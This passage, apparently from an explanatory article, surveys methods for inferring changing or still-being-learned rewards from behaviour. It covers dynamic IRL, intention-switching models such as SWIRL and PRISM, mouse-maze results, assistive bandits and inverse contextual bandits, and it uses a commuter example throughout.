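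$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big] + \nu_t(s)$$

produces exactly the observed behaviour.

We can check this by working backwards from the end. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If $\nu_{t+1}$ gives the value of the next state, that discounted value cancels the middle term of the reward, and the action value is $\log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s)$. Since $\nu_t(s)$ is the same for every action, the softmax rule returns the probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid s)$. These add up to 1, so the value formula gives $\nu_t(s)$ for the current state, and the same argument applies one step earlier. With a reward that stays constant over time, the observer could add a term built from one arbitrary function $c(s)$, but when the reward can change, he can choose a new function at every step.

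A small example has two states, A and B, and two steps. In either state, the agent can stay or move to the other. At each step, it gets a reward of 2 for staying in B and 0 for anything else, and it doesn't discount future rewards.

At the last step only the immediate reward matters. In A, staying and moving are both worth 0, so the agent moves with probability 0.50. In B, it stays with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. The value formula gives A a value of $\log 2 = 0.693$ at that step and B a value of $\log(e^2+1) = 2.127$.

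At the first step, neither staying in A nor moving to B gives an immediate reward, still, but moving puts the agent in the better state for the last step. The log-odds of moving are therefore 2.127 − 0.693 = 1.434, a probability of 0.81. In B, the log-odds of staying are 2 + 1.434 = 3.434, a probability of 0.97.

An observer who ignores the future sees the agent leave A 81% of the time at first and 50% of the time later, and infers that the agent has lost its preference for moving. Setting $\nu$ to zero everywhere gives this interpretation and makes each reward equal to the logarithm of a probability.

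| Action | Constant reward, both steps | Changing reward, first step | Changing reward, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −1.65 | −0.69 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −0.21 | −0.69 |
| Stay in B | 2 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −3.47 | −2.13 |

Both accounts reproduce all the probabilities exactly, so further observation could not distinguish between them. Ana might behave like this in the last week before she moves away. If she had been cycling on stiff mornings so that her legs would be loose the next day, she would have less reason to do so as her last ride approached, even though her tastes had not changed.

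### Few switches or few features

Shehab and colleagues consider two assumptions that narrow the set of possible rewards. The first is that the reward changes as few times as possible. The second is that it depends on only a few features, though their importance may vary.

In the two-state example, assuming that the reward stays constant is enough to recover it, apart from a constant added to every entry. The last step shows that staying and moving have equal rewards in A, and that staying is worth 2 more than moving in B. The agent's preference for leaving A at the first step must therefore come from the value of reaching B, which fixes the rewards in B relative to those in A. But if the agent had stayed in B only 90% of the time at the first step, rather than the 97% implied by the reward recovered above, no constant reward would fit. The observer could then conclude that the reward had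 changed, provided he was right about the softmax rule and the agent's consistency.

For longer records, Shehab and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the fewest switches. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. A reward that fits a stretch also fits the later part of it, so the algorithm can find where the stretch starts by binary search, discarding half of the candidates with each test. It then marks a switch at that point, records the value of each state, and repeats the process on the earlier steps.

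This is called a greedy algorithm because it makes each stretch as long as it can without planning ahead. Here that never leads to extra switches, because any other division of the record must put its last switch at the same step or later, which leaves at least as much earlier behaviour to explain.

The values recorded at a switch don't make the earlier stretch harder to fit. If a constant reward fits that stretch with one set of final values, the observer can make it fit with any other set by adding a term of the $c(s)$ kind to the reward throughout the stretch. The proof in the paper adjusts the reward only at the final step, so the reward would no longer be constant, but applying the adjustment at every step fixes the proof.

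The algorithm finds the smallest number of switches but doesn't establish when they happened. It places each one as early as possible, though later dates may fit equally well. In effect, this applies Stigler and Becker's advice, because the algorithm adds a change of taste only when a constant reward can't explain the behaviour.

Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents whose rewards switched five times in 50 steps as they moved around a grid of 25 cells. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches at the right times.

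| Simulated runs observed | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm misses changes because it accepts any reward whose predictions fall within the margin of error. It errs on the side of caution, but it needs far more data than anyone could collect by observing one person. Each run also repeats the same 50 steps from the beginning, whereas Ana goes through each autumn only once.

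Assuming few switches makes little sense if tastes change gradually. Suppose Ana's reward depends only on exercise and warmth, and exercise matters slightly more to her each day for 60 days. Her reward changes 59 times, but two features are always enough to describe it. If the observer puts each day's rewards in a separate column of a table, the number of features needed is the table's rank, the smallest number of columns that can produce all the others through addition and scaling. Finding the lowest rank is difficult, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a standard substitute, the sum of the table's singular values. The observer doesn't need to know the features in advance.

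In their test, the agent had changing rewards for being at home and being near water. The method recovered the two features and how their importance changed. When the researchers added barriers or cells that were hard to leave, the recovered reward predicted the agent's paths almost as well as the true one, and better than a method that assumed a constant reward. But many sets of features can describe the same table, so the researchers had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, and an observer of a real person has no true features to align with.

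Both assumptions also leave the problem of consistency unsolved. If a choice like Ana's commute has no effect on later days, a rise in consistency can be modelled with one switch and no new features, so either method would classify the rise as a change in what she wants.

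## Methods for tracking a changing reward

Because a freely changing reward can fit any behaviour, a method that tracks one has to restrict how it changes. Researchers who study animals have mostly assumed either that a few goals gradually gain or lose importance, or that the animal switches abruptly between a few fixed reward functions. Both kinds of method can work with hundreds of short, noisy records, whereas the fewest-switches algorithm needed millions of runs.

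### Slow drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward for being in state $s$ at time $t$ as

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a *goal map*, which gives every state a fixed reward, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight on that map at time $t$. For a mouse in a maze, one map might reward the place with water and another the way out. As the mouse drinks, the first weight falls and the second rises. In a maze with 127 locations, two goal maps and their weights over 20 steps have 294 values to estimate, compared with 2,540 for a reward that can change independently at every location and step.

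The weights follow a random walk:

$$\alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \varepsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{k,t} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The drift variance $\sigma^2$ sets how far a weight usually moves in one step. When the observer fits the model, each change in a weight lowers the log-likelihood by the square of the change divided by $2\sigma^2$. Suppose Ana has a single weight, which rises from 0.41 to 2.20 between spring and autumn. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an overnight rise lowers the log-likelihood by 160, while the same rise spread evenly over 100 days lowers it by only 1.6. The fitted weight therefore changes suddenly only if the evidence is very strong. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the reward is effectively constant. If $\sigma$ is very large, each day's weight is estimated from that day's behaviour alone, and a single ride implies an almost infinite preference for cycling.

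The fitting loop starts with random maps and weights. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps in small steps that make the observed moves more probable, with a penalty on large rewards. Then it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights in the same way, with the random-walk penalty. After each change, it recomputes the softmax policy for every time step. It repeats the two adjustments until the estimates converge. Ashwood and her co-authors choose $\sigma$, the number of maps and the discount factor by trying many values and keeping those that best predict trips left out of the fitting.

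The model has no separate consistency parameter, so if Ana became five times as consistent, all her weights would appear to grow fivefold. An observer who tracked several goals might notice that their weights had all grown by the same factor, but an observer who tracked only one goal would have no other weights to compare.

The model also has the agent act at each moment as if its current reward would last forever. The agent is therefore naive in Evans and colleagues' sense, because it never plans for a change in what it wants. If Ana bought a winter bus pass in October because she expected to dislike cycling by December, the model would infer that she liked the bus in October. The switching methods described below make the same assumption.

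In a simulation with a known reward, an agent moved around a 25-cell grid for 50 steps while its interest shifted from water to home. When fitted to 160 runs, the method accurately recovered both maps and how both weights changed over time. But it used one set of weights for all the runs, and Ashwood and colleagues say it needs more than a hundred runs. To study Ana this way, an observer would need about a hundred commuters whose tastes changed on the same schedule.

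### Switching between intentions

Ana might instead have two moods. On energetic days she cycles with probability 0.9, and on lazy days with probability 0.3. If half her spring days are energetic, she cycles on 60% of spring days, and if all her autumn days are energetic, she cycles on 90% of autumn days. The mix of moods changes between the seasons, but the reward function for each mood stays the same. Researchers call the hidden variable that selects the reward function an *intention*.

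The observer knows neither what Ana wants in each mood nor which days belong to which. Expectation-maximisation is a standard procedure for working out both together:

1. Guess $K$ reward functions and a rule for switching between them.
2. Calculate how probable each intention was at each step, given the choices (the expectation step).
3. Re-estimate the switching rule from these probabilities. Refit each reward function too, counting every choice in proportion to the probability that the intention applied at the time (the maximisation step).
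4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

Suppose the observer's current guess is the one above, with both moods equally likely, and Ana takes the bus on Monday. By Bayes's theorem,

$$P(\text{lazy} \mid \text{bus}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.875$$

If she had cycled, the probability of a lazy day would have been 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25.

To illustrate the maximisation step, we use 100 spring days with 60 rides and 40 bus trips, and ignore their order. Each bus trip counts 0.875 towards the lazy mood and each ride counts 0.25. The lazy mood therefore gets 35 bus trips and 15 rides, a cycling rate of 30%. We started with that rate, so the procedure stops. It would also have stopped if we had started with rates of 80% and 40%, or any other pair that averages 60%.

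The observer can distinguish these answers only by the order of the days. If each mood has an 80% chance of lasting until the next day, then after a bus trip on Monday the chance of a lazy day on Tuesday is 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.725. The chance of another bus trip is then about 54%, compared with 40% on an average day. Runs of bus trips are therefore evidence for hidden moods. A week of rain would also produce a run, so the observer has to include the weather in the state.

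### Three rules for the switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, model switches between intentions with a Markov chain, as in Ana's example, and call their method hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Its expectation step uses later choices as well as earlier ones. If Ana cycles on Tuesday, the probability that Monday was a lazy day falls from 87.5% to 79%. The maximisation step estimates the chance of moving from lazy to energetic by dividing the expected number of such switches by the expected number of lazy days. In a Markov chain, the next intention depends only on the current one, so Ana's chance of switching tomorrow is 20% whether she has cycled for one day or for ten.

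SWIRL, short for "switching IRL", lets the chance of a switch depend on the current state too. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, partly because a mouse next to water is likely to have just drunk and to want something else. SWIRL also lets the reward depend on the last few states. Including more past states quickly increases the computation required, since a maze with 127 locations has 16,129 ordered pairs of locations.

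Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid listing such combinations. Their method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the trip after every step. The network gives each intention $k$ a weight $f_k$, and this weight takes the place of the prior in Bayes's theorem:

$$P(z_t = k) = \frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

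Here $z_t$ is the intention at step $t$ and $\pi_k$ is the softmax policy for reward function $k$. If the network had learned that Ana tires after five rides in a row, it might give the lazy mood a weight of 0.8 on the sixth day. A bus trip would then raise that weight to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.02), or about 0.97. The network has about 50,000 adjustable numbers, whereas a Markov chain with three intentions has eight.

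Hierarchical inverse Q-learning and PRISM can find each reward function by solving linear equations rather than by searching for it. The equations use the Hotz-Miller inversion, so they require an anchor. The usual least-squares solution provides one by making the rewards in each state average zero. Dynamic IRL instead assumes that reward depends only on where the animal is.

### Ten thirsty mice

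Researchers have tested all four methods on the same recordings, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Ten water-deprived mice moved freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze has 127 nodes, and at each one a mouse can go left, go right, turn back or stay. One dead end supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds.

| Method | Records used | Drives found |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | 200 similar trips of about 20 steps | Water, home |
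| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 200 similar trips of about 20 steps | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| SWIRL | 238 stretches of 500 steps | Water, home, exploring |
| PRISM | 238 stretches of 500 steps | Water, home, exploring |

In dynamic IRL, the reward for water is high when a mouse enters the maze, and the reward for home overtakes it after about six seconds. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning, mice are more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than from tired to thirsty. A second group of ten mice were not deprived of water and had none in the maze. For these mice, both methods inferred a drive to explore instead of a drive for water.

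The short trips are easier to model because Ashwood and colleagues had used a clustering algorithm to select similar ones. This selection also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, when it might still have been learning the maze. Scores on the short trips are therefore not comparable with scores on the long stretches.

On the long stretches, Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood (computed on records not used for fitting) of −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL, each with three intentions. If these are natural logarithms averaged over moves, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52% and SWIRL gave it 48%. A model with one fixed reward gives about 42%, and guessing among four moves gives 25%.

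PRISM's lead over SWIRL may be smaller than it looks. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step, so the weights can already reflect the move that the policies have to predict. If Sheng and colleagues used those weights for the score, PRISM's score drew on information that SWIRL's likelihood doesn't use. In the extreme case, four intentions could each favour a different one of the four moves everywhere. Selecting the intention that matched the move would then predict it almost perfectly without capturing anything the mouse wants. PRISM's scores are far from perfect, which rules out this extreme case, but a milder version could still raise them.

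### Choosing the number of intentions

The number of intentions, $K$, affects the score about as much as the choice of method does.

| Number of intentions | PRISM's score, mice | PRISM's score, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The mouse scores keep rising past four intentions, although Sheng and colleagues describe them as reaching a plateau there. They chose three because the maze has two obvious destinations and exploration is a third activity, and because SWIRL's main results use three. The two methods therefore agree on three drives partly because Sheng and colleagues followed SWIRL's choice.

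The robot data come from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling, although nobody had labelled these phases. With five or six, it predicted the movements better, but the segments became too short to interpret, so Sheng and colleagues chose four.

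Zhu and colleagues chose the number of intentions using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. For the maze, the best score was for two intentions. For another experiment, the criterion supported either two or three, and they picked three because the result made more biological sense. Ke and colleagues tried two to five for the maze and found that three fitted best. There may be no true number, because the right level of detail depends on what the analyst wants to know. For example, "seeking water" could be one intention, or two if a mouse behaves differently when it is very thirsty.

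### What an intention stands for

Thirst comes and goes, and a mouse's earlier behaviour returns when thirst does. By the rule in the previous section, thirst belongs in the state, so a thirsty mouse that drinks has not changed its preferences. The observer can't see thirst, so the model uses a hidden intention in its place. Methods of this kind therefore suit changing needs better than changing tastes. If Ana acquired a new taste in autumn, a model with two fixed moods fitted to her spring record would have no reward function for it.

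An intention can also stand for a belief. In Zhu and colleagues' other experiment, nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly on 75% of recent trials, the water moved to the other spout. The method found three intentions:

- "Exploitation", in which the mouse repeats a successful choice and switches after a failure. It chose correctly 86% of the time.
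- "Disengaged", in which it chooses at random after a failure (64% correct).
- "Exploration", in which it switches spouts whatever happened last time (56% correct).

The mice explored mostly just after the water had moved. They may have wanted water just as much throughout, and explored because they no longer knew where it was.

The same doubt applies to one of SWIRL's more detailed findings. In the exploring mode, SWIRL assigns a reward of 1.0 to leaving the water port and 0.4 to staying there. Ke and colleagues connect this with the 90-second limit. But a mouse that has learned about the limit may want water all the time and leave only because it knows there won't be any for a while.

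The robot arm's phases are probably not changes of preference either. Someone who wants to move a cup has to reach for it, grasp it and carry it, in that order. If the state recorded whether the gripper was holding the cup, a single reward for delivering it might explain all these phases. In the same way, one preference explained the diner who refused dessert before the main course.

### Drift or switches?

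Zhu and colleagues found that hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted the mice's behaviour better than dynamic IRL, and concluded that intentions probably change in discrete jumps. They also tested both methods in a simulated grid where the agent switched intentions, sometimes when it hit a barrier and sometimes at the eighth step. Increasing dynamic IRL's $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 10, which permits larger jumps, made little difference when there was enough data.

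But the two methods differ in other ways. In the grid, hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted better even when both methods had only one reward function and so could not switch. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their way of solving for the reward. Their method also lets the reward depend on both the action and the location, which gives it more freedom.

Dynamic IRL also uses the same weights for every trip. Suppose each mouse switches abruptly from water to home, but at a different moment on each trip. The fraction of mice still seeking water then falls gradually, so the shared weights have to change gradually too, however large $\sigma$ is. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the average probability of being thirsty declines gradually, although their model only allows abrupt switches.

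The switching model can also use what a mouse did earlier on the same trip. Two mice may reach the same junction after six seconds, one on its way to the water and the other on its way back. Dynamic IRL makes the same prediction for both, while the switching model can make a different prediction for each. A drift model with separate weights for each trip could also do this, so the switching model may predict better because it follows individual trips, not because its switches are abrupt.

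A fairer test would use single trips from around the time of the change. If the weights drift, the mouse should waver at junctions while water and home are about equally attractive. If the mouse switches goals instead, it should turn round once and keep going.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), however, conclude that natural behaviour is better described as a continuous mixture than as a series of abrupt switches. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, they model behaviour as a mixture of movement patterns, or "motifs", which they extract from how each action changes the state. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its motifs. In recordings of freely moving mice, the weights follow a random walk, and several motifs can be active at once, as when a mouse walks and sniffs. These weights matched human labels of the behaviour better than three other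 methods did, including one that assigns a single label to each moment.

Their maze analysis doesn't test this conclusion, because they first used an existing algorithm to divide the trips into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploring. Most motifs belonged mainly to a single mode, which fits a switching model quite well. They did not try to recover rewards from the recordings of free movement. Both conclusions may therefore be right, since a mouse could change its destination all at once while its body turns gradually.

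### Checking the rewards

A method that predicts behaviour better hasn't necessarily found the right reward. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated grid, dynamic IRL predicted the agent's moves less well than hierarchical inverse Q-learning. But with $\sigma = 0.1$, it came closer to the true policy for reaching the goal, as measured by how much the recovered policy loses under the true reward. Its error was 2.97, compared with 5.58 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Dynamic IRL did badly on the agent's other intention, which was to give up and go back.

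SWIRL's simulation also shows that a model can predict behaviour better without recovering the true rewards accurately. The simulated agent got a reward for arriving at the water or leaving it, but not for staying there. All four versions of SWIRL predicted its behaviour better than a model with a single fixed reward did, but only the full version, with state-dependent switching and a reward that depends on the previous location, recovered the true rewards accurately. Ke and colleagues had built the agent to match that version's assumptions. The result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but an observer of real mice has no way to know which version's assumptions hold.

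PRISM's test used a simulated agent with a "frustration" counter. The agent heads for a goal, and the counter goes up by one each time the agent hits a barrier. Its chance of giving up is 15% times the count, up to 90%, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. A Markov chain can't represent this, because the chance depends on how many barriers the agent has hit. PRISM's estimate of the current intention followed the hidden counter closely, and its predictions were the best of the five methods tested, though the results for the errors of the recovered policies were less clear.

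| Method | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward, same solver | 2.06 | 6.74 |

A single fixed reward had a lower error than PRISM on the "goal" intention, although Sheng and colleagues say that PRISM has the lowest error for both intentions. PRISM's advantage over hierarchical inverse Q-learning on "goal" is also well within the variation between test runs.

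Agreement between methods offers some reassurance about the results for the real mice. All four methods found a drive towards water and a drive towards home without being given the location of either. But any observer would expect thirsty mice to want water. The methods are also not fully independent, because they all used recordings of the same ten animals and assumed softmax choice, and two of PRISM's three authors had worked on hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The methods agree less on exploration, where there is no obvious answer to check against. When Ashwood and colleagues added a third map to dynamic IRL for the thirsty mice, the new map repeated the water map instead of showing a drive to explore.

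Wang and colleagues compared the rewards they recovered for the maze with a "ground truth" that they had also inferred from behaviour. They compared both with idealised maps in which the reward was only at the water, only at home, or spread evenly. Both had a correlation of about 0.4 with these maps, so they matched the ideal about equally well, but neither was very close to it. Better evidence comes from their simulated grid with nine known tasks, where the correlation between true and recovered rewards was 0.96.

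Measurements from the brain provide a more independent check. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena while researchers recorded dopamine, a chemical involved in signalling reward. The inferred rewards for two of the five intentions correlated with dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a range of possible rewards for each action instead of a single value, found a correlation of about 0.3 in data from the same experiment. These correlations suggest that the inferred rewards are somewhat related to what the animals found rewarding. But even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in dopamine levels. Dopamine also responds to whether a reward is better or worse than expected, so a perfect reward map might not match it closely.

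### Following changes as they happen

An observer who wants to act on Ana's preferences can't wait for the end of the record. Once the observer has estimated the rewards and the switching rule, they can use a Markov chain to update their estimate of her mood each day from past choices alone. How quickly that estimate responds to a change depends on how long the observer expects a mood to last.

Suppose he is certain that Ana is in her energetic mood, and then she takes the bus three days in a row.

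| Chance that a mood lasts another day | Probability of lazy mood after one bus trip | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 91% | 95% |
| 99% | 7% | 36% | 80% |

With the lower figure, he reacts after one trip but is often wrong, because Ana takes the bus on a tenth of her energetic days anyway. He rarely raises a false alarm with the higher figure, but he takes three days to notice a real change. Choosing the drift variance involves the same trade-off.

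PRISM was designed for complete recordings. Sheng and colleagues also tried adding a prior for the next intention so that it could follow intentions in real time. In preliminary tests, this version predicted about as well as the original, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that tracks changing preferences online, but the preferences it estimates are its own. In one example, someone in a queue cares about fairness at first and more about food as time runs out. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights of its objectives and updates it from recent experience. After a sudden change in conditions, it performed better than agents with fixed weights.

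Its updating rule would be unreliable for inferring someone else's preferences. The agent favours weights under which its expected results look good, and a further term tends to lower the weight on objectives it can't currently achieve. This may help an agent cope with new conditions. But if someone stole Ana's bike, an observer using this rule would conclude that she no longer wanted to cycle.

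## Watching an agent that is still learning

Ana may have cycled more in autumn than in spring because she had learned how much she enjoyed it, but the tracking methods treat every lasting change in behaviour as a change in reward. Suppose she had never commuted by bike before spring. A ride has always been worth 2.20 more to her than a bus trip, but she first estimated the difference at only 0.41. If she chooses by the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, using her estimate in place of the true value, she cycles on 60% of days in spring and 90% in autumn, when her estimate has reached 2.20. Her reward function stays the same, while her beliefs about it improve with experience, unlike the fixed false beliefs considered earlier.

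An observer who lets the reward drift will conclude that she has come to like cycling five times as much. An observer who assumes that the reward is fixed and that she knows it is also wrong. If the seasons are equally long, he sees rides on 75% of all days and infers a preference of 1.10, exactly half the true value.

### Mistakes that last

The usual model of this kind of learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the arm it picks. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) define an inverse problem in which an observer sees a person's choices but none of the payoffs. They then replace the observer with a robot that can override those choices and tries to get the person the best payoffs.

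If the person already knows what she wants and picks the best arm most often, the robot can copy her most frequent choice, and its expected total loss will stay below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. If she is still learning what she wants, the same strategy can fail permanently.

Suppose Ana knows that taking the bus is worth 0.5. A bike ride is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly, and 70% of bike rides go well. She starts by cycling and switches to the bus if her bike rides ever average less than 0.5, which happens once bad rides outnumber good ones. There is a 43% chance that she will switch. If she does, she never goes back, because taking the bus teaches her nothing about cycling. An observer who assumes that she knows her own tastes will then become more and more certain that she prefers the bus.

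A robot that copies Ana's most frequent choice does no better than she does. Chan and colleagues show that once a learner like Ana and such a robot both pick the bus on the same day, neither will ever try cycling again. This makes softmax a poor model of a learner's mistakes, because softmax errors average out over a long record, whereas one unlucky week can determine everything Ana does afterwards.

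A better robot makes her try every option occasionally, but less often as time goes on. Otherwise it picks the option she has chosen most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's average loss goes to zero if the option she picks most often is the one that has worked best so far. Someone who only watches can't make her try options, so they have to wait for her to try cycling again.

An agent that learns poorly can still be easy for an observer to learn from. Suppose Ana either cycles or takes the bus each day, repeating yesterday's choice if it went well and switching if it didn't, a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". If 80% of rides and 70% of bus trips go well, she will cycle on 60% of days in the long run, never settling on the better option. But anyone who knows her rule can tell from each morning's choice how the previous day went. After a ride she cycles again 80% of the time,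 and after a bus trip she takes the bus again 70% of the time, so the observer learns both success rates. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot helping such a person can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the payoffs directly. An observer who doesn't know the rule might attribute the same runs of rides and bus trips to changing moods.

### Learning from a learner

An improving agent can also reveal more than an expert, because it shows what to avoid as well as what to do. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Bob, who watches Alice learn a board game whose rules nobody can explain to him. He sees her lose and correct herself, and wants to understand the game's aim well enough to beat her.

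Their learner improves in rounds. In each round, it works out the value of every action on the assumption that it will otherwise carry on as before, then switches to a softmax policy based on those values. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are its policies before and after one such round, this reward explains the change:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s'))\big]\Big)$$

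$D$ is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here measuring how much the policy has changed in the next state $s'$. The reward $\bar r$ differs from the true reward only by a term of the form $c(s)$, so the observer still needs an anchor.

The example of Ana's legs shows why the second term matters. With the bus worth 0, a ride was worth 0.39 to her on loose legs and −0.46 on stiff ones, and she ended up cycling on 70% of loose-legged mornings and 50% of stiff ones. Suppose she starts out cycling on only 10% of mornings, whatever the state of her legs. In the first round she sees little benefit in loose legs, because she expects to take the bus the next day anyway, so she moves to 61% and 41%. She reaches 70% and 50% only after further rounds. An observer who takes 61% and 41% as her final policy infers rewards of 0.07 and −0.77. An observer who also knows that she started at 10%, and applies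 the formula with the bus fixed at 0, recovers 0.39 and −0.46 exactly.

This calculation requires both policies to be known exactly. Jacq and colleagues also tested an observer who saw only 1,000 moves per round in a small grid world and assumed the wrong consistency parameter. They trained a new agent on the reward the observer inferred and scored it on the true reward. When the learner improved in the way the method assumes, the new agent scored 4.68 and the learner's best policy scored 4.18. When the learner improved in random steps, the new agent scored 3.95 and the learner's best policy 1.76. When the learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its values after every move, the new agent scored slightly lower than the learner (3.65 against 3.99), but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

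In further tests with simulated robots, scores were scaled so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. Agents trained on the inferred reward scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks. They could outperform the learners because the learners had stopped before reaching their best. On the fourth task, a one-legged hopping robot, the score was −0.99, far below the learner's starting point. The robot often fell over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that their method inferred a reward for lying on the ground. So an observer can still infer the wrong reward from a record of improvement if early failures take up enough of it.

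The observer also has to know something about how the agent learns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's policy parameters after each update and looks for a reward that explains the updates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only states and actions, but it assumes a known learning rule and learning rate. The updates depend on the rate multiplied by the reward, so an agent that learns twice as fast from rewards half as large would make the same updates. The observer therefore again has to assume the scale of the reward.

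### Inferring hidden beliefs and hidden rewards

Unlike Jacq's learner, which is learning how to act, Ana may be learning what she likes. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) try to recover both what such an agent is pursuing at each moment and what it would pursue if fully informed. For Ana, these values are 0.41 and 2.20 in spring. Predicting tomorrow's commute requires the first number, while advising her on whether to buy a better bike requires the second.

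In a contextual bandit, each option has a list of features, and the agent's current choice doesn't affect its later options. The average reward from an option is a weighted sum of its features. The agent doesn't know the true weights, and its belief about them is a normal distribution. At each step it draws a set of weights from this distribution and chooses by the softmax rule as if the drawn weights were correct. It then receives a reward, which includes random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and updates its belief by Bayes's theorem.

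With a single feature $x$, a belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and a reward $r$, the update is

$$\frac{1}{v'} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{x^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu' = v'\left(\frac{\mu}{v} + \frac{x\,r}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The same formulas hold for several features, using vectors and matrices. Let $x$ be 1 for a ride and 0 for a bus trip, and suppose Ana starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while $\sigma^2$ is 3. A ride worth 2 raises her mean to 0.5 and lowers her variance to 0.75. After nine such rides her mean is 1.5 and her variance is 0.25, and each further ride moves her mean less. A bus trip leaves her mean and variance unchanged because $x$ is 0.

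If Ana is learning, her behaviour should therefore change after rides, by smaller and smaller amounts, and stay the same over a month in which she never cycles. A change of taste need not follow this pattern. Learning can also look as if she is choosing more consistently. If her mean estimate is 1, she cycles on about 65% of days when her variance is 4, but on 73% when she is certain, because she no longer draws weights far from the mean.

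The observer sees the features and the choices, but neither the rewards nor the beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues recover them with a sampling loop:

1. Guess the true weights, the agent's starting belief, and the weights it drew at each step.
2. Draw a reward for every step from the distribution that these guesses imply.
3. Calculate the belief at every step from the starting belief and these rewards.
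4. For each step, draw two sets of weights from that belief. Keep the first if it makes the observed choice at least as probable as the second does. If it makes the choice only half as probable, keep it half the time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then adjust the true weights and the starting belief to make the sampled histories more probable.
6. Repeat the whole process with the new guesses.

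The observer cannot see Ana's rewards, but her behaviour gives evidence about them. If she cycles more after a certain ride, that ride probably went well, since a good reward would have raised her estimate of cycling's value. If most rides seem to have gone well, the true value of cycling is probably high. The observer can therefore infer that she will come to like cycling more than she yet realises, but only by assuming that she learns in this way.

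A second version of the method drops the updating formula and assumes only that the agent's average weights follow a random walk, as the goal weights do in dynamic IRL. This version is more flexible, but it estimates only what the agent is pursuing at each moment, not what the agent would pursue if fully informed.

### Who gets a liver

Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to American liver transplants, using Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network data on patients registered between 1995 and 2020. They sampled 2,500 donated livers and compared each recipient with two other patients who were waiting at the time. They described each possible match by eight features, including age, blood-type mismatch and three blood tests: creatinine (a marker of kidney function), INR (how slowly the blood clots) and bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails).

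They report each feature's importance as its share of the total weight, ignoring signs, so a rise in the doctors' consistency cancels out. But a feature's share can also fall just because another feature has gained weight.

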